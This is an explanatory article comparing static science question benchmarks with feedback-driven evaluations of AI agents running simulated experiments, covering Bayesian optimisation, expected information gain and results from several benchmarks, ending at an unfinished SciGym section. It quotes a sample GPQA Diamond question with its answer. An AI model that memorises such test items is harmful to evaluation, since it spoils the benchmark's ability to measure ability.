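# Static question-answering benchmarks and feedback-driven evaluation of AI agents in iterative science

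## Background: static benchmarks, agents and the experimental loop

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks of scientific ability are static, meaning that they ask a fixed set of questions with known answers, and nothing the system does changes what it sees next. A feedback-driven evaluation is closer to laboratory work. The system proposes an experiment, receives the result and uses it to choose the next experiment, until its allowance runs out and it has to submit an answer. Both kinds of test are mostly used on large language models, such as those in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request.

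### How a static benchmark works

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a typical static benchmark. David Rein and colleagues built it from 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote for it. "Google-proof" means that a web search should not be enough to find the answer, which Rein and colleagues tested on people. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% of the answers right after an average of more than half an hour with unrestricted web access, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Specialists who held or were working towards a doctorate in the right field got 65%.

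Developers and testers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, gives an example on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart. The energy of a state with lifetime τ is uncertain by roughly ħ/τ, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

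The model is instructed to reason step by step and to finish with a sentence in a fixed format that names one letter. A short program then searches the reply for that sentence and compares the letter with the answer key, without scoring the reasoning.

Humanity's Last Exam covers more subjects and is harder. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium organised it and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best. The public set has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, with 41% of them in mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers prohibited open-ended questions because a grader must be able to check each answer against a reference.

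The organisers also tested each submitted question on several leading AI models first, and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these, and the organisers cut them down to the public set and a private set, which they hold back to detect models that are overfitted to the public questions. The organisers acknowledge that early scores were very low (2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for OpenAI's o1) partly because they had removed the questions that models could answer.

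About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer instead of a multiple-choice selection. Another language model marks these answers, since equivalent forms such as "0.5" and "1/2" should both count. The organisers also asked each model to rate its confidence, and most reported high confidence in wrong answers.

### Where models stood in late 2026

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Vals AI ranking with 95.45%, or about nine wrong answers out of 198. Twenty-six models scored above 90%, and the gap between first and second place was equivalent to half a question. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one strong model from another. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026), another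 testing company, dropped it from its composite index of model ability on 4 September.

Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer. The organisers recorded 25.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. By August 2026 the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That score covers only the 2,158 questions without images, so it is not strictly comparable with the organisers' figure. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with a refined version of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. At the same time, it added Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and gave it more weight than the refined exam.

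Neither benchmark tests the ability to do research. *Humanity's Last Exam* states that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026), which introduces a test of open-ended data analysis, classes both exams as tests that establish scientific literacy but do not examine the conduct of research.

### Agents and the experimental loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking an action, seeing the result and acting again. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems in chemistry, describes the model as a controller that breaks a goal into actions, calls tools, observes feedback and revises its plan. Most earlier chemistry models perform one fixed step, such as predicting a property from a molecular structure. The chemist then decides what to do with the prediction, whereas an agent makes some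 of those decisions itself.

In an experimental loop, the outcome comes from outside the model, so a system can iterate without running an experiment. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SciAgent*, built a system for olympiad mathematics in which one component writes a solution, another reviews it and a third improves it, until the solution passes enough reviews. They chose this design because a long deduction can fill the model's working memory before any useful feedback arrives. But every criticism comes from a language model going over the same problem again, and the loop includes no measurement.

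The oracle supplies the outcome of each experiment. It may be a table of recorded data, a statistical model fitted to such data, a simulator or a real laboratory. The interactive environment is the program or laboratory that accepts the agent's experiments and returns their outcomes, and the outcomes an agent receives during a run are its feedback. Outcomes vary widely in cost and reliability. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that in chemistry they range from cheap rule-of-thumb scores to simulations, spectra and laboratory assays. An evaluation therefore needs a budget, which limits the number of experiments, the time or the money an agent may use in one run.

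A little notation makes the loop exact:

- T is the task: the goal, the experiments on offer and any background in the instructions.
- aₜ is the agent's action at step t, here its experiment number t, and oₜ is the outcome.
- hₜ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ) is the history of actions and outcomes so far.
- n is the budget, here a number of experiments.
- s is the final submission.

At each step the agent chooses its next action from the task and the history, aₜ₊₁ = choose(T, hₜ). The oracle returns oₜ₊₁, and the pair (aₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) is added to the history. When the budget runs out, the agent submits s = submit(T, hₙ), and the evaluator scores the submission, the steps that led to it, or both.

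Suppose an agent has ten runs in which to raise the yield of a chemical reaction. It tries 60 °C and gets a yield of 31%. It then tries 80 °C and gets 44%, so 90 °C looks like a reasonable third experiment. If the run at 80 °C had yielded 12%, a lower temperature would have looked better. Two agents with the same task can therefore end up with quite different data, and each has only the evidence from the experiments it chose. If measurements are noisy, it may also be worth using some of the runs to repeat an experiment.

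A static benchmark is the case n = 0. The history is empty and the submission depends only on T, so anything in the answer that isn't in the question must come from the model's reasoning and its domain knowledge, which is what it knows about the subject before running any experiment. A one-shot score is the score for a single answer given without feedback.

### What a run can aim at

Often the aim is to find the best conditions. The agent submits a set of conditions x, such as a temperature, a solvent and a catalyst, and the evaluator looks up or measures the resulting value f(x). An agent can do very well at this without knowing why the conditions work.

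In other runs the agent has to find the law or mechanism behind the outcomes. A mechanism explains what causes the results, while a formula may fit them without identifying the cause. BoxingGym and SciGym, two collections of simulated experiments, set tasks of this type. The evaluator may ask for predictions under new conditions, or compare the agent's explanation with the rules inside the simulator. This aim also affects which experiments are worth running. Heating a reaction until it fails is a wasted run if only the yield matters, but the temperature at which it fails may show which of two explanations is right.

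An agent may also be asked to improve a working solution, usually a computer program. It changes the program, runs it again and keeps or discards the change. The agent can rewrite any part of the program, so it isn't limited to adjusting a short list of settings. It also gets more detailed feedback, because it sees a score along with error messages and logs that can point to the fault.

### Bayesian optimisation

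Engineers and scientists had automatic methods for finding good settings well before language models existed. Bayesian optimisation is the one that matters most here, because it suits problems in which each experiment is expensive and the budget is small. It works as follows:

1. Run a few starting experiments.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For every candidate x that remains untested, the model supplies a predicted value, mean(x), and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is, the standard deviation sd(x).
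3. Use both numbers to pick the next experiment.
4. Run it, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. It rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar results, and it expresses the similarity of two settings as a correlation between their outcomes. The simplest case has a single noiseless result. Suppose that before any experiment the model expects a yield of 0.50 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that a run at 80 °C then gives 0.70. For a candidate whose outcome has correlation r with that run, the prediction becomes

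mean(x) = 0.50 + r × (0.70 − 0.50)

sd(x) = 0.20 × √(1 − r²)

At 82 °C, with r = 0.9, the predicted yield is 0.68 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.09. At 120 °C, with r = 0.1, the prediction is 0.52 and the standard deviation is still almost 0.20. The experiment greatly reduces the model's uncertainty at nearby temperatures but barely changes it at distant ones.

Step 3 needs a rule for trading a high prediction against a large uncertainty. GP-UCB, which stands for Gaussian process upper confidence bound, has a very simple one: pick the x that maximises mean(x) + beta × sd(x). The number beta sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. With beta = 2, two candidates might compare like this:

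| Candidate | mean | sd | mean + 2 × sd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The rule picks A because A could plausibly reach 0.80, although B has the better prediction and will almost certainly be close to 0.70. If the experiment on A returns 0.58, A is no longer uncertain and loses its bonus. The rule then picks B, one experiment later than it would have by prediction alone, provided that the result for A has not changed the prediction for B.

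Choosing A is exploration, which means running an experiment where the model is uncertain to learn whether a better result lies there. Choosing B would be exploitation, which means running one where the results so far predict a high value. The rule only exploits when beta is zero, and it picks the most uncertain option when beta is very large. In this example, the choice switches at beta = 1.25. The budget also matters, because exploring early in a run leaves time to act on a discovery, while a discovery on the last experiment can't be refined.

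### Numerical optimisation and reasoning about a domain

GP-UCB only does numerical optimisation. It uses the values measured so far to search for the settings that give the best value. A standard Gaussian process treats temperature as a number, and doesn't account for a particular solvent boiling at 65 °C unless a person builds that into the model. A run produces a good setting and a fitted surface, but doesn't explain the chemical mechanism behind them.

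A language model's training text includes information about solvents, boiling points and catalysts. The model may use it to rule out half the candidates before the first experiment, or may take an odd result as a sign that the catalyst has broken down and change its plan. This is reasoning about a domain, which means using knowledge of the subject and what the experiments reveal about causes to decide what to try and to explain what happened.

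Either ability can produce the same final yield. One agent might start with a nearly ideal recipe remembered from the literature and gain nothing from its nine remaining experiments. Another might start with a poor guess and reach the same yield by using each result to improve the recipe. An evaluator who sees only the best yield from each run cannot tell which agent learned from its experiments.

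## What a one-shot score leaves out

The writer of a GPQA question makes most of a scientist's decisions before the model receives it. The writer chooses which quantities to state, ensures they are correct and sufficient, and decides where the problem ends. The example question about two quantum states supplies both lifetimes, but in a laboratory someone would first have to decide that the lifetimes were worth measuring.

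### Decisions that a fixed question removes

An agent might have ten runs in which to raise the yield of a reaction. It first has to choose what to vary and what to measure, which could include by-products as well as the yield. It then has to use the results. If the yield drops to 12% at 80 °C and the agent goes on to 90 °C as planned, it hasn't learned from the experiment. A one-shot answer can't reveal this failure because the agent never receives a result.

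The agent may also have to revise a belief. Suppose it thinks the catalyst breaks down above 100 °C, and a run at 110 °C then gives the best yield so far. It should either drop the idea or repeat the run in case the measurement was wrong. Similarly, the agent may have to recover from its own errors. If it entered the wrong concentration in its third run, it has to notice this and reconsider whatever it concluded from that run.

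The agent also has to divide a limited number of runs among the variables it tests. If it has ten runs and uses six on temperature, only four remain for the solvent and the catalyst. It must also decide when to stop. If it reaches its target on the seventh run, it can skip the other three, but if it settles for a mediocre yield, it has stopped too early.

### Accuracy per step and success over a whole run

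Many research tasks are chains in which each step depends on the one before. If a task has k steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pᵏ. A model that is right 95% of the time on single steps would complete about 36% of 20-step tasks (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, it would complete 82%. An improvement from 95% to 99% looks small on a benchmark close to saturation, but it more than doubles the success rate over 20 steps.

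Feedback can break this calculation because it allows correction. Suppose that a test after each step exposes an error with probability c, and that the agent then gets one more try with the same chance of success. The probability that it leaves the step correct becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × p

If the test catches every error, p′ is 0.9975 and the agent completes 95% of the 20-step tasks. If the test catches half of them, p′ is about 0.974 and the agent completes 59%. Three agents with the same 95% score on single steps could therefore complete 36%, 59% or 95% of these tasks, depending on how often they find and repair their mistakes.

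In real runs, an agent that has misunderstood the goal will probably make the same mistake on its second try, so the chance to correct itself helps little. It may also misread a noisy result and change a step that was right. On the other hand, some tasks don't need every step to succeed. In a search for good reaction conditions, one excellent recipe gives an excellent best yield even if the other nine are poor. The per-step score doesn't show how much these effects matter, and the direct way to find out is to run the same tasks with and without feedback.

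### The same tasks with and without feedback

van Dijk and Vrkic (2026), in *SCIDESIGNBENCH*, did this for inverse design, in which the model starts from a desired result and has to find a design that produces it. One kind of task is to choose a dose and a dosing interval that give a drug a certain peak concentration in the blood. A simulator solves the equations for how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and a program checks the outcome against the targets. The benchmark has 520 tasks in 14 domains, including gene circuits, optical coatings and chemical reactors.

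With one turn, the model submits a design and the task is over. With more turns, it receives the required value, the achieved value, the relative error and a pass or miss label for each target, and can then revise the design. These are the percentages of tasks solved from scratch, in the ten domains that have results for all seven models:

| Model | 1 turn | Up to 5 turns | Up to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
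| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6 | 62.5 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 43.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 53.0 | 55.0 |

Every model more than doubled its score within five turns, and the ranking changed. Sonnet 4.5 led at one turn, but Opus 4.6 rose from fourth place to first at 20 turns. That swap is weak evidence on its own, because the two models were only 5.2 points apart at one turn and 6.5 at 20, and the errors reported for each domain imply an uncertainty of nearly 3 points in each one-turn score. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 provide stronger evidence. They started about a point apart, and the one that started lower finished 11 points ahead.

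van Dijk and Vrkic call the ability to use long feedback "orthogonal to zero-shot competence", meaning unrelated to the one-turn score. That is too strong for their own table. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and GPT-4o comes last in both.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because the longer settings give a model more tries as well as more information. Sonnet 4.5's one-turn score for tuning controllers is 1.7%, or one success in 60, which shows that the one-turn figures average over three separate attempts at each of 20 tasks. In the longer settings, a task counts as solved if any turn of any attempt meets all the targets, so the five-turn setting, with three attempts, allows up to 15 tries. Even without feedback, a model with an independent 29% chance on every try would solve over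 99% of tasks in 15 tries. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repetition would help much less than that, but it would still raise scores. Separating the two effects would require scoring the best of 15 tries without feedback, which none of the benchmark's settings does.

The 20-turn setting is one continuous attempt, so it adds only five tries to the 15 and removes the fresh starts. This may partly explain why five of the seven models gained five points or less. Van Dijk and Vrkic found that models mostly made small adjustments and had trouble abandoning a design that wasn't working.

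In a second set of tasks, models start with an existing design and must change it to meet new targets. With one turn, all seven models scored higher on these tasks than on design from scratch, although one of the ten domains differs between the two sets. With 20 turns, all seven scored lower than they did from scratch on the same nine domains. Opus 4.6 scored 68.3%, compared with 73.3% from scratch, and GPT-4o scored 41.7%, compared with 52.2%. A one-turn test alone would therefore have given the opposite impression of a starting design's value. A starting design seems to help when a model can't revise its work, but over a long run it can keep the model close to a poor solution.

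Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, found a similar improvement in engineering design. They collected 101 tasks in nine fields, such as robotics, structures and digital hardware, and used engineering simulators to check each design. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 12 models and settings they tested, passed 34% of the tasks in one shot. For 71 of the tasks, they then gave four models their previous designs with the scores, measurements and diagnostic logs, and asked them to improve the designs. The models' first attempts at these 71 tasks did slightly worse than on the full set, but after ten iterations o3 passed close to 60% of them.

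Repetition probably explains some of this gain too. In the one-shot test, each model tried every task three times. Of the tasks o3 passed at least once, it passed 61% all three times. Combined with its 34% average, this means o3 passed between 40% and 46% of all tasks at least once with no feedback.

Analogue circuits were the exception. Every model scored zero on the five analogue tasks in one shot, and the models that iterated still failed after ten rounds. Guo and colleagues also sorted the one-shot failures of three models by cause. Missing domain knowledge and broken constraints were the most common, while arithmetic errors made up 9% or less. A model can learn from a simulator log that its amplifier has too little gain, but it needs to know some circuit design to act on that.

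For coding, *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) included a control for repetition. A language model cut problems from three existing benchmarks down to one-sentence summaries. One problem is to calculate how long an airline passenger waits for lunch, and its summary leaves out the order in which the attendants serve the seats. A simulated user, another language model with access to the full question and a correct solution, comments on each of the tested model's attempts for up to five rounds and is instructed not to give the solution away. In the control, the tested model gets the same summary and criticises its own work for five rounds, without the simulated user.

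On APPS, one of the three benchmarks, the ten models passed an average of 33.5% of test cases when they had the full question and one attempt. When they had the summary and criticized their own work, they passed 3.4%. Paragraphs of comments from the user raised this to 38.1%, and comments on particular lines of code raised it to 42.8%. Extra rounds therefore helped little without outside information, at least when the question lacked essential details.

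The ranking of the models changed as well. Pan and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings on a scale where 0 means the same order and 0.73 means unrelated orders. The distance between the one-shot ranking and the ranking with code comments was 0.22 to 0.35, depending on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, some models moved four places out of ten. The best models mostly stayed near the top, and the weaker ones moved more. The user's code comments also led some of the stronger models to make a program worse, and this happened more often when the user had correctly judged whether the program worked than when the user had misjudged it.

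Feedback from a simulated user still differs from experimental feedback. The simulated user knows the solution and can point towards it, while a chemical reaction only produces a result, such as a yield, that the model has to interpret. A model could do well with the simulated user by following instructions carefully, even if it couldn't work out what an unexpected result means.

### Static tests built from research work

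Other researchers have kept fixed questions but based them more closely on scientific work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to break real research projects into recurring pieces of work, called scenarios. Their Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) has 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios across biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. All have multiple-choice or short answers that a program can mark.

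GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond. On SDE, the best model in each field scored between 60% (chemistry and physics) and 75% (materials). Within chemistry, GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to the reactions that could make it) but 23% on finding a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. A chemist deciding whether to use the model for a project would want both scores, which an average chemistry score doesn't show.

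BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released on 6 November 2026, tests whether a model can read the raw results of everyday biology experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes the benchmark's 100 routine tasks and argues that tests built on figures from scientific papers can miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory data. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo drew the tasks from real experiments. The tasks include images of gels, photographs of bacterial colonies on plates, and instrument readings. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks at a high reasoning setting, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

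In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. Mistakes like these would damage an experimental loop from the start, because the agent would revise its plan based on a result it had misread. An interactive environment that returns a clean number, such as a yield of 44%, doesn't test whether the agent can read raw results correctly.

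OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), which announces another expert-written test, says that existing benchmarks do not fully capture some parts of research, including deciding what to do next under uncertainty. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built a static test of that decision, *LabBench*. They work at Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce such tasks for AI developers. Each of the 20 tasks starts from a real moment in a drug-discovery or genomics project. The agent gets the laboratory's records up to that point and must commit to a next step. A grader then marks that step against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

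GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for each runs from about 33% to 49%. The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, but 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

To test whether the agents lacked the necessary knowledge of biology, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed to evidence Astra already had, without stating the answer, and Astra then got all five right. In one task, a compound that kills cells also set off a strong early signal in the NF-κB pathway, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it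 second. When the added sentence said to rank first the experiment that could tell "a cause from a bystander", Astra's score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

In another task, all five agents chose a DNA preparation method because its fragments had the larger peak size. They overlooked a broad shoulder in the trace, which came from uncut DNA. After a hint to judge the whole size distribution, Astra made the same choice as the laboratory, but its score for the full task rose only from 35% to 40%.

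The model evidently had the relevant knowledge in these cases, but the hints also supplied part of the reasoning. Knowing that the next experiment should separate a cause from a side effect is a large part of knowing which experiment to run. Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task once and chose tasks that Astra had already failed, so Astra might have corrected some of its decisions by chance on a second run without a hint.

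Freezing the decision also means that the agent never finds out what its experiment would have shown, so LabBench tests the choice of an experiment but not what the agent does with the result. The agent may lose marks for an experiment that would have worked just as well as the laboratory's, whereas an interactive environment could run both.

### How well static scores predict success in a loop

The second part of SDE makes it possible to check this directly. Song and colleagues set up eight projects that draw on the same scenarios as the questions. In each project, a model proposes candidates such as molecules or equations, a simulator or other calculation evaluates them, and a program carries the promising ones into the next round.

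Question scores were a reasonable guide to performance in several projects. The leading models were good at questions about molecular properties, gene manipulation and algebra, and did well in projects on optimising molecules, editing genes and finding equations. All the models were weak on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most failed to beat a simple evolutionary search on a related physics project.

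In two projects, models did better than their scores on questions suggested. No model did well on questions about transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. But GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons, among 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals. The program that selected candidates for the next round contributed to this result.

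In retrosynthesis, the models scored well on questions but struggled to produce valid multistep routes, and did no better than traditional software. The oldest model, GPT-4o, did best. Newer models more often wrote invalid molecules when producing a route. Much as in the chain calculation, one invalid molecule can ruin a route whose other steps are fine.

The results cover only eight projects, a handful of models and one search strategy, so they can't establish how strongly question scores are linked to success in a feedback loop in general. They show that the link varies with the task and that a low question score doesn't rule out success in a loop.

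One good reason to keep using static tests is their lower cost. Attempting each of the 260 from-scratch tasks in SciDesignBench once takes 260 replies with one turn per task and up to 5,200 with 20 turns, with a longer history to read at each turn. Cost led van Dijk and Vrkic to limit the number of attempts, and Song and colleagues could afford to run only some of their models on the projects. The same money buys many more static questions, which makes the scores more precise. The difference is far larger in a real laboratory, where each turn uses up materials and days of work.

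Static questions also make it easier to find where a model goes wrong. OpenAI makes this case for FrontierScience, its set of expert-written science questions, while accepting that the discoveries a model helps to make are the more important measure. Every model receives the same information, so a tester can compare two models question by question and repeat the test when a new one comes out. In a loop, a lucky early experiment may explain the gap between two agents. The hints in LabBench depended on the fixed information in static tests, which let Reilly and colleagues add one sentence and leave the rest of the task unchanged. In a live run, the first different choice would also have changed the evidence for every later one.

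## How a simulated laboratory tests an agent

A simulated laboratory replaces physical experiments with a program. The designer writes the rules of a small world and hides them from the agent, which can only run experiments and observe the outcomes. Each experiment is quick and cheap, so a tester can repeat a whole investigation many times. The designer knows the true rules, so they can mark the agent's conclusions as right or wrong.

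### The parts of an environment

An outbreak of disease in *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a simple example. It has seven parts:

- The hidden system is a formula. By time t, each person has caught the disease with probability 1 − e^(−θt), where θ is the infection rate. The agent knows neither the formula nor θ.
- The permitted experiments are counts. The agent picks a time between 0 and 2 and learns how many people have the disease by then.
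- The noise comes from chance. The formula only fixes a probability, so two counts at the same time can differ.
- The tools depend on the agent. The basic one only reads and writes text, while another can also write and fit statistical models.
- The budget is ten experiments.
- The submission is a set of predicted counts for new times and, in some runs, a written explanation.
- The scorer compares the predictions with the simulator's values.

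A run begins when the environment sends the agent a goal and a description of the available experiments. The agent replies with a time, such as 0.5. The environment checks that the time is valid, draws a random count from the formula and returns it. The agent reads this count alongside any earlier ones and picks another time. At the end, the environment sends the test times, the agent returns its predictions, and the scorer computes an error from the differences.

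A fault in any part of a simulated laboratory can distort the score. For example, an agent that recognises the hidden system from its training data can answer without experimenting. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) guard against this by replacing the name of every component in SciGym with a random four-character code.

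The permitted experiments may also be unable to distinguish between the possible explanations. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) simulates nerve cells that each contain an extra mechanism. The agent starts with results from a short pulse of current and a weak one, which Murphy chose because they leave most of the mechanisms hard to tell apart. Some mechanisms show up clearly only after a negative current, so an agent that can't apply one could fail however well it reasoned.

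*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two other collections, ChemBench and NewtonBench, the noise is a fixed function of the input. An agent that repeats an experiment there to average out the noise gets exactly the same number and wastes part of its budget.

A programming error in using the tools or submitting an answer can look like a scientific failure. In SciGym, an agent whose submitted model won't run gets three more rounds to fix it. If it still won't run, the scorer grades the incomplete model the agent started with. If the budget for experiments is very large, an agent can try nearly everything without choosing well, and if it is very small, one lucky experiment can decide the result. The scorer may also accept a wrong rule that happens to predict the test cases, or the test cases may reveal the rule.

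### Expected information gain

Each of BoxingGym's ten environments is a generative probabilistic model, a program that draws hidden parameters at random and then generates random outcomes for whatever experiment the agent chooses. The scorer can therefore calculate how informative an experiment is expected to be before its result is known, so a well-chosen experiment gets full credit even if its outcome is unlucky.

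The measure is called expected information gain, or EIG. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces it to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. For an experiment d with possible outcomes y,

EIG(d) = average over y of [ H(p(θ)) − H(p(θ | y, d)) ]

Here p(θ) is the probability assigned to each value of the hidden parameter before the experiment, and p(θ | y, d) is the probability afterwards. The entropy H measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 when the answer is certain. The average weights each outcome by its probability.

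Suppose the infection rate in the outbreak is either 0.5 (slow) or 2 (fast), with equal probability, and the agent can test one person. The uncertainty at the start is 1 bit. At time 1, that person has the disease with probability 39% if the outbreak is slow and 86% if it is fast. There are two possible results:

- A positive test has a 63% chance. It raises the probability of a fast outbreak to 69%, which leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty.
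- A negative test has a 37% chance. It lowers the probability of a fast outbreak to 18%, which leaves 0.69 bits.

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.69 ≈ 0.82 bits, so the expected information gain (EIG) is about 0.18 bits. At time 0.1 the two probabilities are 5% and 18%. The test will probably be negative in either case, and the EIG is only 0.03 bits.

In the real environment θ can take any positive value, so Gandhi and colleagues estimate the EIG by simulation. They draw a value of θ, generate an outcome from it, and divide the probability of that outcome under that value by its average probability under many other draws of θ. The average logarithm of this ratio over many outcomes approaches the true EIG. They then calculate the agent's regret, which compares the EIG of its experiment with the highest EIG among 100 random experiments, and a low regret means the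 agent chose well.

This calculation treats the formula as known and only θ as uncertain, but the agent may not know that infections follow this formula. An experiment that would rule out a rival formula can therefore get a poor score if it reveals little about θ. Yuh and colleagues use a broader EIG in their own discovery system, which adds information about which formula is right to information about the parameters.

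### Explaining the findings to a second agent

Gandhi and colleagues test an agent's understanding by having it explain its findings to a second agent, which they call the novice. After ten experiments, the first agent writes an explanation of limited length. The novice, always GPT-4o, reads it and predicts new outcomes without running any experiments. If the explanation captures what the first agent learned, the novice should predict about as well as the first agent.

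The table shows errors averaged over five runs, with GPT-4o in both roles and instructions that described the subject. An agent that predicted the average outcome every time would get an error of zero, and negative numbers are better.

| Environment | An experiment | Error before any experiment | Error after ten | Novice's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | Count infections at a chosen time | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
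| Peregrine falcons | Count the population at a chosen time | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Predators and prey | Count both populations at a chosen time | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Student tests | See whether a student gets a question right | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Dugong growth | Measure a sea cow of a chosen age | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Moral dilemmas | Ask whom a driverless car should save | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
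| Cancer survival | See whether a patient is alive after surgery | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Signal sources | Measure a signal at a chosen place | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 |
| Delayed rewards | Offer money now or more money later | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Emotions | Ask how a gambler feels about a result | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.90 |

GPT-4o ended with a negative error in five of the ten environments. In four others, its error was higher after ten experiments than before the first. The increase for delayed rewards is far larger than the variation between runs, and Gandhi and colleagues think the model gave too much weight to a few observations. The increases for signal sources and emotions could be due to chance.

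Because the novice is the same model as the agent, the agent's errors before any experiment roughly indicate how the novice would do without an explanation. By that comparison, the explanations helped a lot with falcons and the outbreak but made no difference for student tests. For cancer survival, they appear to have misled the novice, whose error was 1.00, compared with 0.04 for a model with no information. Murphy left the novice test out when he reused BoxingGym in 2026 because he found that its scores varied so much.

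Gandhi and colleagues tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several small open ones. GPT-4o had the lowest regret. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments. The agent that could fit statistical models did no better overall than plain GPT-4o, often because it fitted a straight line to a curved relationship.

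These results are now out of date. Murphy ran Claude Opus 4.7 on seven of the environments, again comparing agents with and without statistical software. In his own agent, the language model only proposes formulas, while software fits them, weighs them against the data and chooses experiments. This agent matched or beat a rebuilt version of the original model-fitting agent in all five environments where the task was to find one formula. Both agents solved the delayed-rewards task almost perfectly, although it was one of GPT-4o's worst environments. Murphy scored predictions differently, so his figures can't be compared directly with those in the table.

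Choosing between formulas remained difficult for a stronger model. Yuh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the results of 20 random experiments and a list of 12 formulas that included the true one, with all names and descriptions removed. The model picked the true formula in 18.5% of 27 runs in BoxingGym environments, compared with 8% for random guessing and 63.0% for a statistical rule. The rule averages how well each formula fits the data over all the parameter values considered plausible beforehand, which penalises formulas that fit only because they are very flexible.

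The choice of formula also affected predictions. In BoxingGym, when software carefully fitted the formulas Opus picked, the error was 39% higher than when Opus predicted the outcomes directly. When it fitted the formulas the statistical rule picked, the error was 33% lower than with Opus's direct predictions. But Opus picked the true formula slightly more often than the rule in ChemBench (98.9% against 96.7%) and clearly more often in NewtonBench (90.0% against 78.6%). Both methods used the same experiments, so these figures measure how well each used the data, not how well it chose experiments.

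### SciGym: finding missing reactions

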